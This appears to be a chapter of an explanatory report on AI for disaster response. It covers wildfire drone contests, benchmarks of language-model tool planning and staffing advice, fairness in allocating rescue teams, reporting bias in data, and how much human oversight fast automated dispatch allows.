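No one won the $3.5 million grand prize. XPRIZE (2026) announced awards of $4.55 million on 23 September, which included prizes from the competition's separate contest for detecting fires from space. The awards rank the teams against each other, so they are poor evidence of how well a system would do in service. Anduril won the detection bonus even though it missed two fires out of three. The judges may also have considered factors such as false alarms and position accuracy.

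Better software might fix Anduril's misses, which were a problem of sensing and data fusion. It may do little to help put the fire out if the nearest drone is 20 kilometres away, because extinguishing a fire depends much more on flying time and how much each drone can carry. Slow detection also makes this harder, because it gives the fire time to grow, and small drones can only extinguish one that has barely started.

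Finding a fire may be more useful to a fire department than putting it out automatically. A confirmed position within 10 minutes lets a dispatcher send a crew or a helicopter while the fire is still small, even if no drone drops water. That would be advice mode, and the results of the finals support it more strongly than they support automatic firefighting.

### Three fires per system

The biggest weakness of the finals as evidence is the small number of trials. If a system detects one fire out of three, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, at 95% confidence. A system that extinguishes none of three fires could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. A weak system could also have won by luck. If one success in three attempts had been enough for the grand prize, a system that puts out only 30% of fires would have had a 66% chance of winning it.

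The conditions were also easier than in a bad fire season. XPRIZE chose a remote, sparsely populated site partly to avoid hazards on the ground, and specialists from the University of Alaska Fairbanks managed the airspace. Over a real wildfire, drones may have to share the sky with helicopters and air tankers. The teams also knew which day they would be tested, whereas a drone in service might sit in its box for three months and then have to take off at once.

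Neither the Alaska finals nor the drone-swarm simulation described earlier shows how a controller performs when it has to divide real aircraft and sensors among competing emergencies. The Alaska finals used real equipment, but there was little competition for it. Anduril's fires came one after another, so the software never had to choose which of them to leave burning. The simulation did have ten regions to cover, but all of its aircraft and sensors were simulated.

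The DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, stages mass-casualty scenes rather than fires. Drones and ground robots look for casualties and estimate their injuries from a distance to help medics decide whom to treat first. The contest tests sensing and estimation in conditions closer to rescue work, but people still allocate resources.

### Can a language model run the tools?

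A command post may have separate programs to forecast rain, predict flood depth and analyze satellite images. Someone has to choose the right programs and pass results between them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do this from a request in ordinary language. A language model that uses other software this way is called an agent.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models plan such work. It uses 26 published tools for jobs such as counting people in bad weather, finding landslides and assessing building damage. Experts defined 81 permitted connections, in which one tool's output can serve as another's input. The researchers used these to build 233 tasks, the longest of which takes nine steps. A single tool is enough for 35 of the tasks, 166 need several in a row, and 32 have a step whose result feeds more than one later step.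 GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, and experts checked in two rounds that they matched the correct plan and did not give it away.

A model receives the request and a description of every tool, but not the list of permitted connections. A flood task might require it to forecast the rain, convert the forecast into another format, and feed the result into the flood-depth tool. The model's plan counts as correct only if every tool, input and connection matches the reference plan.

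The researchers tested 14 models with five planning methods. In the simplest, the model writes the whole plan at once. With chain-of-thought, it first reasons in writing. With ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and choosing the next tool. Tree-of-thought compares several partial plans and keeps the best, and RAP explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Nashville researchers used for ambulances.

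| Model | Whole plan at once | Best result | Method for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2% | 73.4% | Tree-of-thought |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.5% | 66.5% | Whole plan at once |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 65.7% | RAP |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.9% | 65.7% | ReAct |
| Ministral-3B | 10.3% | 36.9% | ReAct |

Chen, Yin and colleagues conclude that the model's capacity matters more than the planning method, and this holds for the weakest models. But Qwen3.5-9B matched GPT-5.4 when each used its best method, and it is small enough to run on a single good computer. This is encouraging for disaster response because a model that runs at the command post keeps working when the internet connection fails.

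Tree search made some weak models worse. Ministral-3B, for example, fell from 10.3% to 3.9% with RAP. Here the language model has to judge its own unfinished plans, whereas in Nashville a simulator estimated how each choice would turn out. Searching through more plans doesn't help if the model judges them badly.

### Where the plans go wrong

The researchers traced each failure to the first step that differed from the correct plan, since one early mistake often makes the later steps wrong too. With four of the five planning methods, 50% to 58% of failures began with the choice of a wrong tool. Many of the tools sound alike. For example, one finds anomalies in forests and another in cities, while one detects objects in fog and another in poor light.

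The next most common mistake was giving the right tool the wrong input, which accounted for about 30% of failures with those four methods and 50% with RAP. For example, a plan might sharpen a blurred satellite picture and then send the original to the damage-assessment tool. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the whole plan at once, it picked the right tools in the right order for 61% of tasks but got the complete plan right for only 39%. Most of the remaining failures were plans with extra steps that sounded reasonable but nobody had requested.

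Reasoning in writing before planning could also lower a model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.9% when it wrote the plan immediately and 36.1% when it reasoned first, mainly because it made many more mistakes with inputs. The researchers attribute this to "instruction clash", in which having to write freely interferes with following a strict format. A further test that enforced the format through the model's interface instead of the prompt supported this explanation. A software team can fix this kind of failure much more easily than a model's confusion between similar tools.

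Longer plans were much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got only about 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right. A 97% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would result in 89% of four-step plans being completed. The actual drop is far larger, probably because one-step tasks don't require the model to connect steps correctly.

These scores probably understate what AI can do now, because Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study. With 233 tasks, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so Gemini's five results, which range from 68% to 73%, do not clearly show which planning method suits it best.

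### A plan that nobody runs

DisasterBench checks the plan without running it, so its scores could understate or overstate how well the models would perform in use. In a real system, a tool that receives a file in the wrong format usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again. Chen, Yin and colleagues list this kind of feedback as future work. The strict scoring may also fail some plans that would have worked, for example if a model lists two independent steps in the opposite order.

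But many mistakes produce no error message. If an agent runs the forest tool on a picture of a city, the tool may well return a map, and the map may look plausible. Feedback from the software would not reveal the mistake, and a busy commander might not notice it.

The benchmark also leaves out errors in the tools. Suppose an agent gets 57% of four-step plans right, and each tool gives a correct result 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four tools give correct results in about 66% of cases, so the agent gives a correct final answer about 37% of the time. The damage-mapping results described earlier suggest that 90% is optimistic for some tools.

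The scoring also treats all mistakes equally. An unnecessary step might waste ten seconds, while a wrong flood-depth map might send an ambulance into deep water, but either one makes an otherwise correct plan count as failed. None of the 26 tools dispatches responders, so a perfect score would show that a model can assemble information for a commander, but not whether it can decide which street gets the boat. The researchers warn against treating the tested systems as ready for decision support.

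### How many firefighters does a fire need?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, come closer to allocation. Their agent recommends how many people to assign to a wildfire each day and how much money to budget for it. Language models are unreliable at working with raw maps and coordinates, so the researchers built software that turns geographic data into a short written summary:

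1. Satellites report hotspots, with a resolution of 375 metres. The software groups hotspots that are close together and draws an outline around each group.
2. It looks up what is inside and near each outline, including the population, vegetation, terrain, nearest fire stations, temperature, wind and dryness of the fuel.
3. It writes these facts into a fixed form with units, marks missing values as missing, and adds the most similar days from past fires.
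4. The language model rates six factors, such as how hard the terrain is and how easily crews can get there, and then gives its two numbers. From the second day on, it also receives its own previous answer and a summary of what has changed.
5. A checking program rejects answers with the wrong units or numbers outside the allowed range, and asks the model again.

The researchers used 14 large Californian fires from 2020, nine as past examples and five as the test. They treated the daily reports from each fire's incident command as the correct answers. They compared ten language models with two simpler methods. One was a formula that estimates the workload from the fire's heat and size. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that learns from sequences, which they trained on the nine earlier fires.

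For personnel, the formula always beat the LSTM. The table shows how far the language models' average error was above or below the formula's.

| Fire | GPT-5 | o3-mini | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CZU Lightning | −11% | −29% | −29% |
| El Dorado | −28% | +29% | −28% |
| LNU Lightning | −31% | −73% | −73% |
| SCU Lightning | −18% | −21% | −43% |
| August Complex | +4% | −7% | −7% |

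Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that their agents consistently outperform both simpler methods. The last column supports this, but it shows only the model that did best on each fire, and an agency would have to choose its model before the fire. No single model beat the formula on all five fires. On the CZU fire, seven of the ten models did worse than the formula.

The results for budgets are somewhat better. GPT-5's error was 4% to 21% smaller than that of the better of the two simpler methods on every fire.

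The geographic summary seems to help. During five days of the SCU fire, GPT-5 without the summary recommended two to three times as many personnel as were actually deployed, because it relied mainly on the fire's heat and area. With the summary, it accounted for the small number of people living nearby, and its recommendations came close to the actual numbers. On the CZU fire, GPT-5-mini without the summary underestimated the cost by a factor of more than four on the peak days. With the summary, it accounted for the dense evergreen forest and growing population in the fire's path. These two cases were chosen as illustrations, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

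The models were not compared with a forecast that repeats the previous day's actual staffing number. Such a forecast might do well, since staffing on a large fire usually changes gradually, and any incident commander has that number. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training text probably includes news reports about these famous fires. That can't have helped very much, given how far off they were without the geographic summary, but testing them on fires that happened after their training would settle the question. Such a test could also include newer models, since the ones here date from 2025 or earlier.

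### Matching what people did

The deeper problem is that the staffing numbers in the daily reports may not be the correct answers. They record how many people each fire got, which may be far fewer than it needed. Lightning started several of these fires within days of each other in August 2020, and they needed the same crews at the same time.

Suppose a fire needed 2,000 firefighters but only 800 were available. A model that recommends 800 gets a perfect score, while one that recommends 2,000 has an error of 1,200, even though it correctly identified the shortage. Training or choosing models by this measure would favour those that reproduce past shortages and any habits commanders had, such as sending more help to the places that complained loudest.

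Fire outcomes would be a better test in principle, but nobody can observe what a fire would have done with twice as many crews. Researchers could estimate this with a fire simulator, though the simulator could be wrong. They could also ask experienced commanders to judge recommendations without knowing whether a person or a model made them. Commanders can be wrong too, but they could say when the historical number of crews was too low.

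The agent also considers each fire separately. If it recommends 1,500 firefighters for each of two fires and the state has only 2,000, its recommendations don't help decide which fire should get fewer than recommended.

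## Whom does the controller help first?

An earthquake traps 20 people in a city and six in a nearby valley. Four rescue teams are available, and each has time to work in only one of the two places. A team saves five people in the city, where the victims are close together, or three in the valley. A third team in the valley would find nobody left to save, so these are the sensible plans:

| Teams in city / valley | Saved in city | Saved in valley | Total saved |
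|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 20 |
| 3 / 1 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 18 |
| 2 / 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 6 | 16 |

Before the controller can find the best plan, someone has to decide what "best" means. The objective function, the quantity that the software maximises or minimises, expresses that decision. The optimisation methods described earlier work with almost any objective, even a badly chosen one.

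If the controller maximizes the number of lives saved, it sends all four teams to the city. If it maximizes the share of people saved in the worse-off district, the second and third plans tie at 50%, and breaking the tie by total lives saved sends three teams to the city and one to the valley. Giving everyone an equal chance requires a lottery, and helping the most urgent cases first requires an estimate of how long people in each place can survive.

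### The largest total

The argument for saving the most lives is that every life counts the same, wherever the person is. *Systemising triage*, an analysis of COVID-19 guidelines, traces this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Someone who knew only that they would be one of the 26 victims would also choose the rule of saving the most lives, because it gives them a 77% chance of survival, against 69% and 62% under the other plans. But people in the valley know where they live, and this rule gives them no chance of survival.

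When help runs short, disaster medicine tends to favour saving the most lives. The World Medical Association's earlier disaster statement, WMA (1994), told doctors to set priorities that would save the greatest number of lives, considering only patients' medical status and likely response to treatment. In October 2023, the association withdrew it and adopted a broader statement, WMA (2023), at the same meeting. In ordinary times, the new statement gives priority to patients with the greatest need, provided they can benefit. In extreme shortages, it allows doctors to set some patients aside if others are likelier to benefit or if more people can be saved.

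OCHA's *INSARAG Guidelines Vol II Man B* (2020) is the United Nations guidance for international rescue teams. For collapsed buildings, it puts sites with confirmed survivors ahead of sites with possible survivors, and sites with more victims ahead of sites with fewer. It ranks buildings rather than districts, so if the city's 20 victims were spread evenly across ten buildings and the valley's six were all in one, the valley's building would come first. INSARAG's *GRG Items and Current Status* (2025) scheduled a revision of the guidelines for 2026, so the details may have changed.

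The main objection to maximising the total number of rescues is that it can repeatedly exclude the same people. A team might save only three people in the valley because it has to carry them out. *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa* raises this problem in hospital triage, where rules for saving the most lives can exclude disabled people because they may need more care. A controller that maximises rescues per hour would exclude care home residents in the same way, even if nobody had entered disability as a factor.

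### A guarantee for the worse-off district

Raising the lowest share saved keeps a district from getting no help just because it is harder to reach. In the example, this saves 18 people instead of 20. Researchers call this loss, as a share of the best possible total, the price of fairness. Here it is 10%. With only two teams it would be 20%, because sending both to the city saves ten people and splitting them saves eight. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) uses this measure to compare plans for repairing electricity grids after disasters. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show that the price has no upper limit under some definitions of fairness, and they propose other definitions under which it does have one.

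Two people die because of this rule, which is a serious objection to it. The rule's outcome also depends on where someone drew the district boundaries. If the valley consists of two separate hamlets with three victims each, the 3 / 1 plan leaves one hamlet with no help. The rule then requires the 2 / 2 plan, under which two more people die, although the same people are trapped in the same places.

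### Equal chances and urgent cases

A lottery can give all 26 people the same chance of surviving. The controller would choose the 3 / 1 plan with probability 2/3 and the 2 / 2 plan with probability 1/3, and each team would choose at random whom to dig out. A victim in the city would then survive with probability 2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 67%, and a victim in the valley with probability 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 100%, also about 67%. On average, 17.3 people would survive.

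This respects the idea that everyone has an equally strong claim to rescue. But a third of the time the draw would save 16 people when 20 could be saved, and a commander would have to explain that to the families. In practice, triage systems based on equality usually serve people in order of arrival, according to *Emergency department triage*. *Among equity and dignity* found that some European COVID-19 guidelines used this order to choose between patients with the same urgency and needs. In a disaster, serving people in order of arrival favours those who still have a working phone.

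Researchers disagree about whether fairness on average is enough. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) recommends it for food banks, which serve the same people repeatedly, but recommends that one-off disaster relief be fair in its actual outcome. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) treats disaster relief as a repeated process in which shares can even out over many rounds. That makes sense for weekly water deliveries but not for rescuing people from collapsed buildings, because they can't wait for a later round.

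Helping the most urgent cases first works best when everyone else can wait. Suppose people in the valley will die within an hour and those in the city can survive much longer. If two teams rescue everyone in the valley and still have time to work in the city, all 26 people live. If nobody can wait, as in the original example, sending two teams to the valley first saves only 16. The most urgent cases can also be the hardest to rescue, and a team might spend its whole shift on one person who dies anyway.

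### One ambulance, three measures

Dispatch software rarely counts lives directly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the reward as something the decision-maker chooses, such as expected response time or coverage, which often means the share of calls that an ambulance can reach within a time limit. These sound like technical details, but they can send the same ambulance to different people. In this invented case, a service has one spare ambulance and can use it to shorten one patient's wait:

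| Patient | Wait without / with the spare ambulance | Chance of survival without / with it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken leg on a remote farm | 30 / 15 minutes | 99% / 99% |
| Asthma attack | 9 / 7 minutes | 95% / 96% |
| Cardiac arrest | 7 / 4 minutes | 20% / 40% |

A controller that minimises average response time sends the ambulance to the farm, because that saves 15 minutes. One that maximises coverage within eight minutes sends it to the asthma patient, the only one whose wait crosses that limit. One that maximises expected survival sends it to the cardiac arrest.

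A time limit is easy to audit, but helping someone who is already past the limit doesn't improve the software's score. If the limit is under 20 minutes, for example, cutting a village's wait from 40 minutes to 20 adds nothing. Average response time counts that improvement, but it treats a minute as equally valuable to every patient. Expected survival comes closest to what most people want from an ambulance service, but it needs a survival estimate for each patient, and dispatchers find it hard to judge severity by phone. A service could reasonably use expected survival for conditions such as cardiac arrest, where the effect of delay is well known, and separately limit how long anyone else waits.

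### Places that look less needy

All these rules depend on knowing who needs help. If nobody reports the six people in the valley, the controller sends all four teams to the city, even under the rule that protects the worse-off district. A partial count can also change the plan. If 12 people are trapped in the valley but only six are reported, the controller following that rule sends one team, which still saves three people, only a quarter of those trapped. With the full count, it would send two teams.

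*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studied reports of street flooding to New York's non-emergency line after three storms. It estimated that reporting rates were 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), which covers about a million reports of everyday problems in New York and Chicago, found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. People may call more readily when their lives are in danger, so the gaps could be smaller for rescue calls.

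Agostini and colleagues' model uses reports to infer which areas are flooded. It assumes that neighbouring areas tend to flood together, and that a flooded area's chance of reporting depends on factors such as its population, income and racial make-up. The estimated chance of reporting ranged from about 10% to 90%. If an area has a 50% chance of being flooded before anyone looks at its reports, a lack of reports lowers that chance to 9% where the reporting rate is 90%, but only to 47% where it is 10%.

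The researchers then chose 100 silent areas to inspect after Hurricane Ida in 2021. When they used a model that allowed for different reporting rates, the inspected population was more like that of all the silent areas, and non-white residents and people without a high school degree were less neglected. The model was no better at ranking areas by their later reports than one with a single reporting rate. That comparison is inconclusive because later reports come from the same residents with the same reporting habits. Matching the population also doesn't prove that the inspections went to the right places, since floods don't affect all groups equally.

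Phone location data have similar gaps. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of these data with the census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. In data pooled from many apps, coverage (tracked users per resident) rose with population to the power of 0.35, so a municipality with ten times as many people had about 2.2 times the coverage. Facebook's coverage was almost unrelated to population. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) warns that phone location data may under-represent elderly, rural and poor people, who can be especially vulnerable in a disaster.

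In the Mexican data, poorly covered municipalities also tended to be next to each other, especially in the multi-app source. This is a problem for any correction that relies on neighbours. If a whole valley has few phones, villages that send little or no data are surrounded by others like them, and the model may classify them all as not flooded.

Satellite images avoid the need for phones, but the software that reads them can add its own bias. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI models that interpret both images and text. When the request named no place, the models detected real damage in 68.5% of cases. Detection fell to 54.5% for the same images when the request named a place with no well-known disaster history. Naming the place where the disaster had happened raised detection to 72.7%, but it also increased false alarms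 on intact buildings from 7.4% to 12.6%.

The bias also affected simulated rescues. Models with one team to send to either a damaged or an intact site chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name and the damaged site had the obscure one. In a related test that gave both place and date, telling models to rely only on the image removed most of the extra false alarms but cut detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Leaving out the place name seems a better first step, though some models also guess the location from the image and report more damage if they associate that place with war. No human analyst checked the answers in these tests, and the results don't apply to damage classifiers that never receive a place name.

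Unequal data can also perpetuate themselves. Suppose two districts each have 100 flooded homes, and residents report 60 in the north and 30 in the south. The controller divides its 12 crews in proportion to the reports, sending eight north and four south, and each crew finds four unreported flooded homes. The records now show 92 flooded homes in the north and 46 in the south. A forecasting model trained on those records would predict twice as much flooding in the north, and the controller would station more crews there before the next storm.

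An agency can interrupt this cycle by sending some scout drones to randomly chosen places that no one has called from, and recording the results even when the drones find nothing. This uses flying time that could have gone to known emergencies, but the results are the only data that don't depend on who called.

### Fairness in OPTIC-ER

*OPTIC-ER*, Mary Tonwe's dispatch system for underserved African communities, claims to make emergency response fairer in real time. Its reward penalises only the extra delay compared with the fastest suitable facility. Tonwe argues that this is fairer than minimising the average response time, because a mistake receives the same penalty in a remote village as in a city.

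But the reward ignores how far away the fastest facility is. Sending help from the nearest clinic earns a perfect score of 1 whether that clinic is five minutes from the person or 60. The system also assumes that every facility has unlimited capacity, so it never has to choose between two people and doesn't address the four-team problem.

The simulation covers Rivers State in Nigeria and uses 184 real facilities, most of them in and around the city of Port Harcourt. Tonwe generated the incidents artificially, placing 60% around population and industrial centres and the rest at random. Travel times assume a constant speed and never change.

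On the test set, OPTIC-ER chose the fastest facility every time. The nearest facility was the fastest 62.94% of the time, and always choosing it added about 17 minutes to the average response time. This shows the value of using road travel times instead of distance, but it is weak evidence for the learned policy, because sorting the delays in the policy's input would also have scored 100%.

The fairness score covers only the 197 of 500 test incidents that were "solvable". The other 303 apparently had no suitable facility that the software could reach by road. Some of these may come from map errors, since Tonwe found roads that were wrongly disconnected. Others may involve the people with the worst access to help, and a fairness score that leaves them out can be perfect even if they get no help.

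OPTIC-ER's planning maps are probably more useful for fairness than its dispatcher. They show where response times are long and suggest sites for new facilities. In the Khana area, for example, the software predicts that one new healthcare facility would cut the average response time from about 19 minutes to just over five. That would bring help closer to people, although the prediction assumes the same fixed travel times and unlimited capacity.

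### Who sets the weights, and when

Software designers often choose the weights by default, as in the drone swarm described earlier, but they have no special authority to decide whose rescue matters more. The 2023 WMA statement says that people affected by such decisions have a right to know the criteria. WMA (2011), a declaration on disaster preparedness that the association revised in October 2026, asks governments to consult the public, including marginalised communities, on disaster plans. An elected council could do this and then set the priorities, within the limits of discrimination law, with advice from doctors and rescue crews. It would have to do so before a disaster, because there is no time during one.

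Setting the order in advance also makes it harder for whoever complains loudest to change it, and gives staff something to rely on. *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* cites a test of a pandemic triage tool in which nearly 30% of triage officers lacked confidence in their decisions and about 55% of cases needed arbitration.

The council would need to see how its weights affect the allocation of teams before approving them. Suppose it wants to give the valley some protection, so it counts each life saved there as *w* lives in the city. The three plans then score 20, 15 + 3*w* and 10 + 6*w*. If *w* is 1.6, all four teams go to the city. If it is 1.7, two teams go to the valley. No weight makes the compromise of three and one score highest on its own, so a commander who adjusted the weight slightly during the rescue could move two teams at once. Requiring at least one team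 for any district with confirmed survivors would produce the compromise directly, and is much easier to explain to the public.

There is still a case for letting priorities change during a disaster. In its 2023 statement, the WMA says triage must be flexible enough for rapidly changing circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a planner allocating ventilators and finds that greater scarcity makes the planner more likely to put efficiency ahead of the worst-off patients. In the earthquake example, the council might accept a 10% loss with four teams but not a 20% loss with two. It could write the rule beforehand so that the minimum applies only when at least three teams are available.

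Commanders should be free to correct facts, such as how many people are trapped or how long a team needs, at any time. Changing the priorities should be harder. The software could first show the commander that the change would save 18 people instead of 20, then record the reason and restore the agreed rule after a few hours unless someone renews the change. It should also log corrections to the facts, because a commander who can't change the valley's weight could get the same result by raising the number of victims reported there.

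## What can human oversight achieve when decisions come fast?

A controller that issues 300 reassignments an hour leaves one supervisor 12 seconds for each. A proper check takes longer, because the supervisor has to read the call, find the boat on the map and see which street would lose it. At 45 seconds per check, the supervisor can review 80 reassignments an hour, and the other 220 either wait or go out unchecked.

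Checking all 300 would take three hours and 45 minutes of work every hour. Four supervisors could just manage it, but each would be busy 94% of the time. They would also have to avoid approving orders that conflict, such as two that together leave a district without boats.

Developers still tend to present human oversight as the main safeguard. For example, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes plans for "human-in-the-loop" mechanisms in a system that assesses injuries, so that it supports expert responders rather than replacing their judgment. The protection this gives depends on how many decisions the person can check and how well they can check them.

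### How many drones can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this with a formula called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the formula as

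fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone can search alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle six drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator spends a minute on each of the other five, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This is optimistic because it assumes that the drones take turns, and that the operator always notices which drone needs help and never sits idle while one is waiting. If requests come at random and some take longer than others, but the averages stay the same, a drone typically waits almost a minute and a half for the operator, even though the operator is idle about a fifth of the time.

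Nehme and Cummings also give a corrected formula, which adds two waits to the interaction time, one while the vehicle is in the queue and one before the operator realises that it needs help. If these last 60 and 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from six to 5/2.5 + 1 = 3.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found in simulations that accounting for the time drones wait for their operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%, which would reduce six drones to two. The main cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even when a highly automated system needed the operator only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%, which would reduce six drones to about four.

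A low average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator shared by ten robots learning manual tasks would be busy only 8.5% to 31% of the time, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. In a flood, one failed radio mast could trigger alerts from ten drones simultaneously, and if each alert took a minute to handle, the last drone would wait nine minutes.

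*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision with six experienced drone pilots. Each pilot wore a headset showing a miniature 3D city and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers froze each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display, and asked the pilots how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute.

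| Drones | Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | Workload (out of 10) | Inspection points covered, of 532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | about 480 |

The larger fleets got more done, but the pilots knew less about them, so high output is poor evidence of close supervision. With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped improving the plan and reacted to alerts instead. One pilot said that five drones would be comfortable in the real world and that 15 was only for a simulator. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit on fleet size, and the larger fleets also had more GPS faults to keep track of.

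*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes a five-day field exercise in Karlsruhe in which robot operators practised responding to a nuclear accident. There too, the demands on their attention were the main cause of poor performance. Adding operators helps, but a strict division of duties may not be the best way to organise them. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 people and eight real robots, concludes that some overlap in duties gave operators more flexibility and more trust in each other.

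### What approval costs

Suppose a smaller controller issues 60 orders an hour, at random moments, and three of them are wrong. One supervisor takes 45 seconds to check each order, catches two of the three wrong ones, and blocks one correct order, which delays a patient by 10 minutes. In approval mode, each order waits an average of 68 seconds for the supervisor to become free. With the 45-second check, the average delay is 113 seconds per order.

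Suppose that in veto mode the supervisor has 60 seconds to object and checks half of the orders in time. The table also includes automatic mode and a variant in which the crew sets off immediately and the supervisor recalls them if the check finds a mistake.

| Mode | Delay from checking, all orders | Wrong orders carried out | Good orders blocked | Added waiting if a wrong order costs 30 minutes | Added waiting if it costs 3 hours |
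|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 113 minutes | 1 | 1 | 153 minutes | 303 minutes |
| Veto | 60 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 125 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Automatic | None | 3 | None | 90 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Automatic with recall | None | 1 | 1 | 48 minutes | 198 minutes |

With these numbers, requiring approval works better than the plain automatic mode only if a wrong order wastes more than about an hour. This is because approval delays every patient, while a wrong order usually harms only a few.

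This is the main argument against compulsory approval, and a serious one. In the invented ambulance example from the previous section, a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival fell from 40% to 20% as the wait rose from four minutes to seven. At that rate, a 113-second approval would lower the patient's chance of survival by more than 12 percentage points. Such deaths are easy to overlook, because investigators will look into an ambulance that went to the wrong address but probably not into a correct order sent two minutes late.

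Recall does best in both columns because a person checks the decision while the crew is already on its way. A recalled crew loses less than four minutes driving out and back. But recall needs a working radio link, and it is useless for irreversible actions, such as dropping a load of water. Crews also become less willing to cooperate if they have to turn round often.

### Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts

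The table is based on the assumption that people act on what they see. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that tested whether they do. The software in the trial listens to emergency calls and, every second, estimates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. If the probability crosses a threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's screen.

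Over 16 months, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert for about half of these calls but not for the rest. The main comparison covered the 654 calls that a national registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests and that met the trial's other conditions.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, while the software took about 1.4 minutes. Dispatchers who trusted every alert would therefore have recognised these arrests some 20 seconds sooner, and would also have recognised the 22 that they missed.

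The alerts may still have helped, because the trial's result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost seven points. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so there was little room for improvement, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a 10-point difference.

Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82% of those in the alert group were false. The software did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell a well-founded alert from a weak one. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

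If the software had sent an ambulance for every alert across the 169,049 calls it analysed, it would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of only 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught. That may be worthwhile on an ordinary day, but in a flood, those 28 journeys might lead to more deaths than they prevent. Each alert could instead prompt the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes seconds and uses no ambulance.

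### Following a planner's orders

The Copenhagen software only raised suspicions, but researchers at Southampton, Nottingham and other universities tested software that allocates people. They used a game called AtomicOrchid, in which players with phones ran around a campus to rescue virtual targets before a virtual radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud.

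Ramchurn et al., in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, compared one session where a person at headquarters assigned tasks with two where a planner sent assignments directly to players. Each session had 16 targets and a different group of eight players. The team without the planner rescued eight targets, and the teams with it rescued 12 and 11. Players lost health when they entered the cloud, and their average health was 40 without the planner and 91 and 72 with it.

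In the one session without the planner, headquarters sent 43 task assignments by message, and only two led to a rescue, largely because of confusion and misunderstandings. When the planner assigned the tasks, headquarters could concentrate on steering players around the cloud. One session is thin evidence, though, because that team may simply have been weaker.

Players rejected 11 of the planner's assignments, each time because it would have split up a team or paired people who were far apart. The planner then looked for another plan. Headquarters could also correct the planner's mistakes. In one case, the planner had calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could, but headquarters sent them anyway. They ran faster than the planner had assumed and rescued the target.

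*A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives* describes a later version of the planner, which was part of HAC-ER, a larger system that also combined public reports and drone pictures. In this version, headquarters had to confirm or change each assignment before players received it. Players completed 28 of the 39 approved assignments, compared with 21 of the 51 that the earlier planner had sent directly. The researchers credit the higher completion rate largely to the human in the loop.

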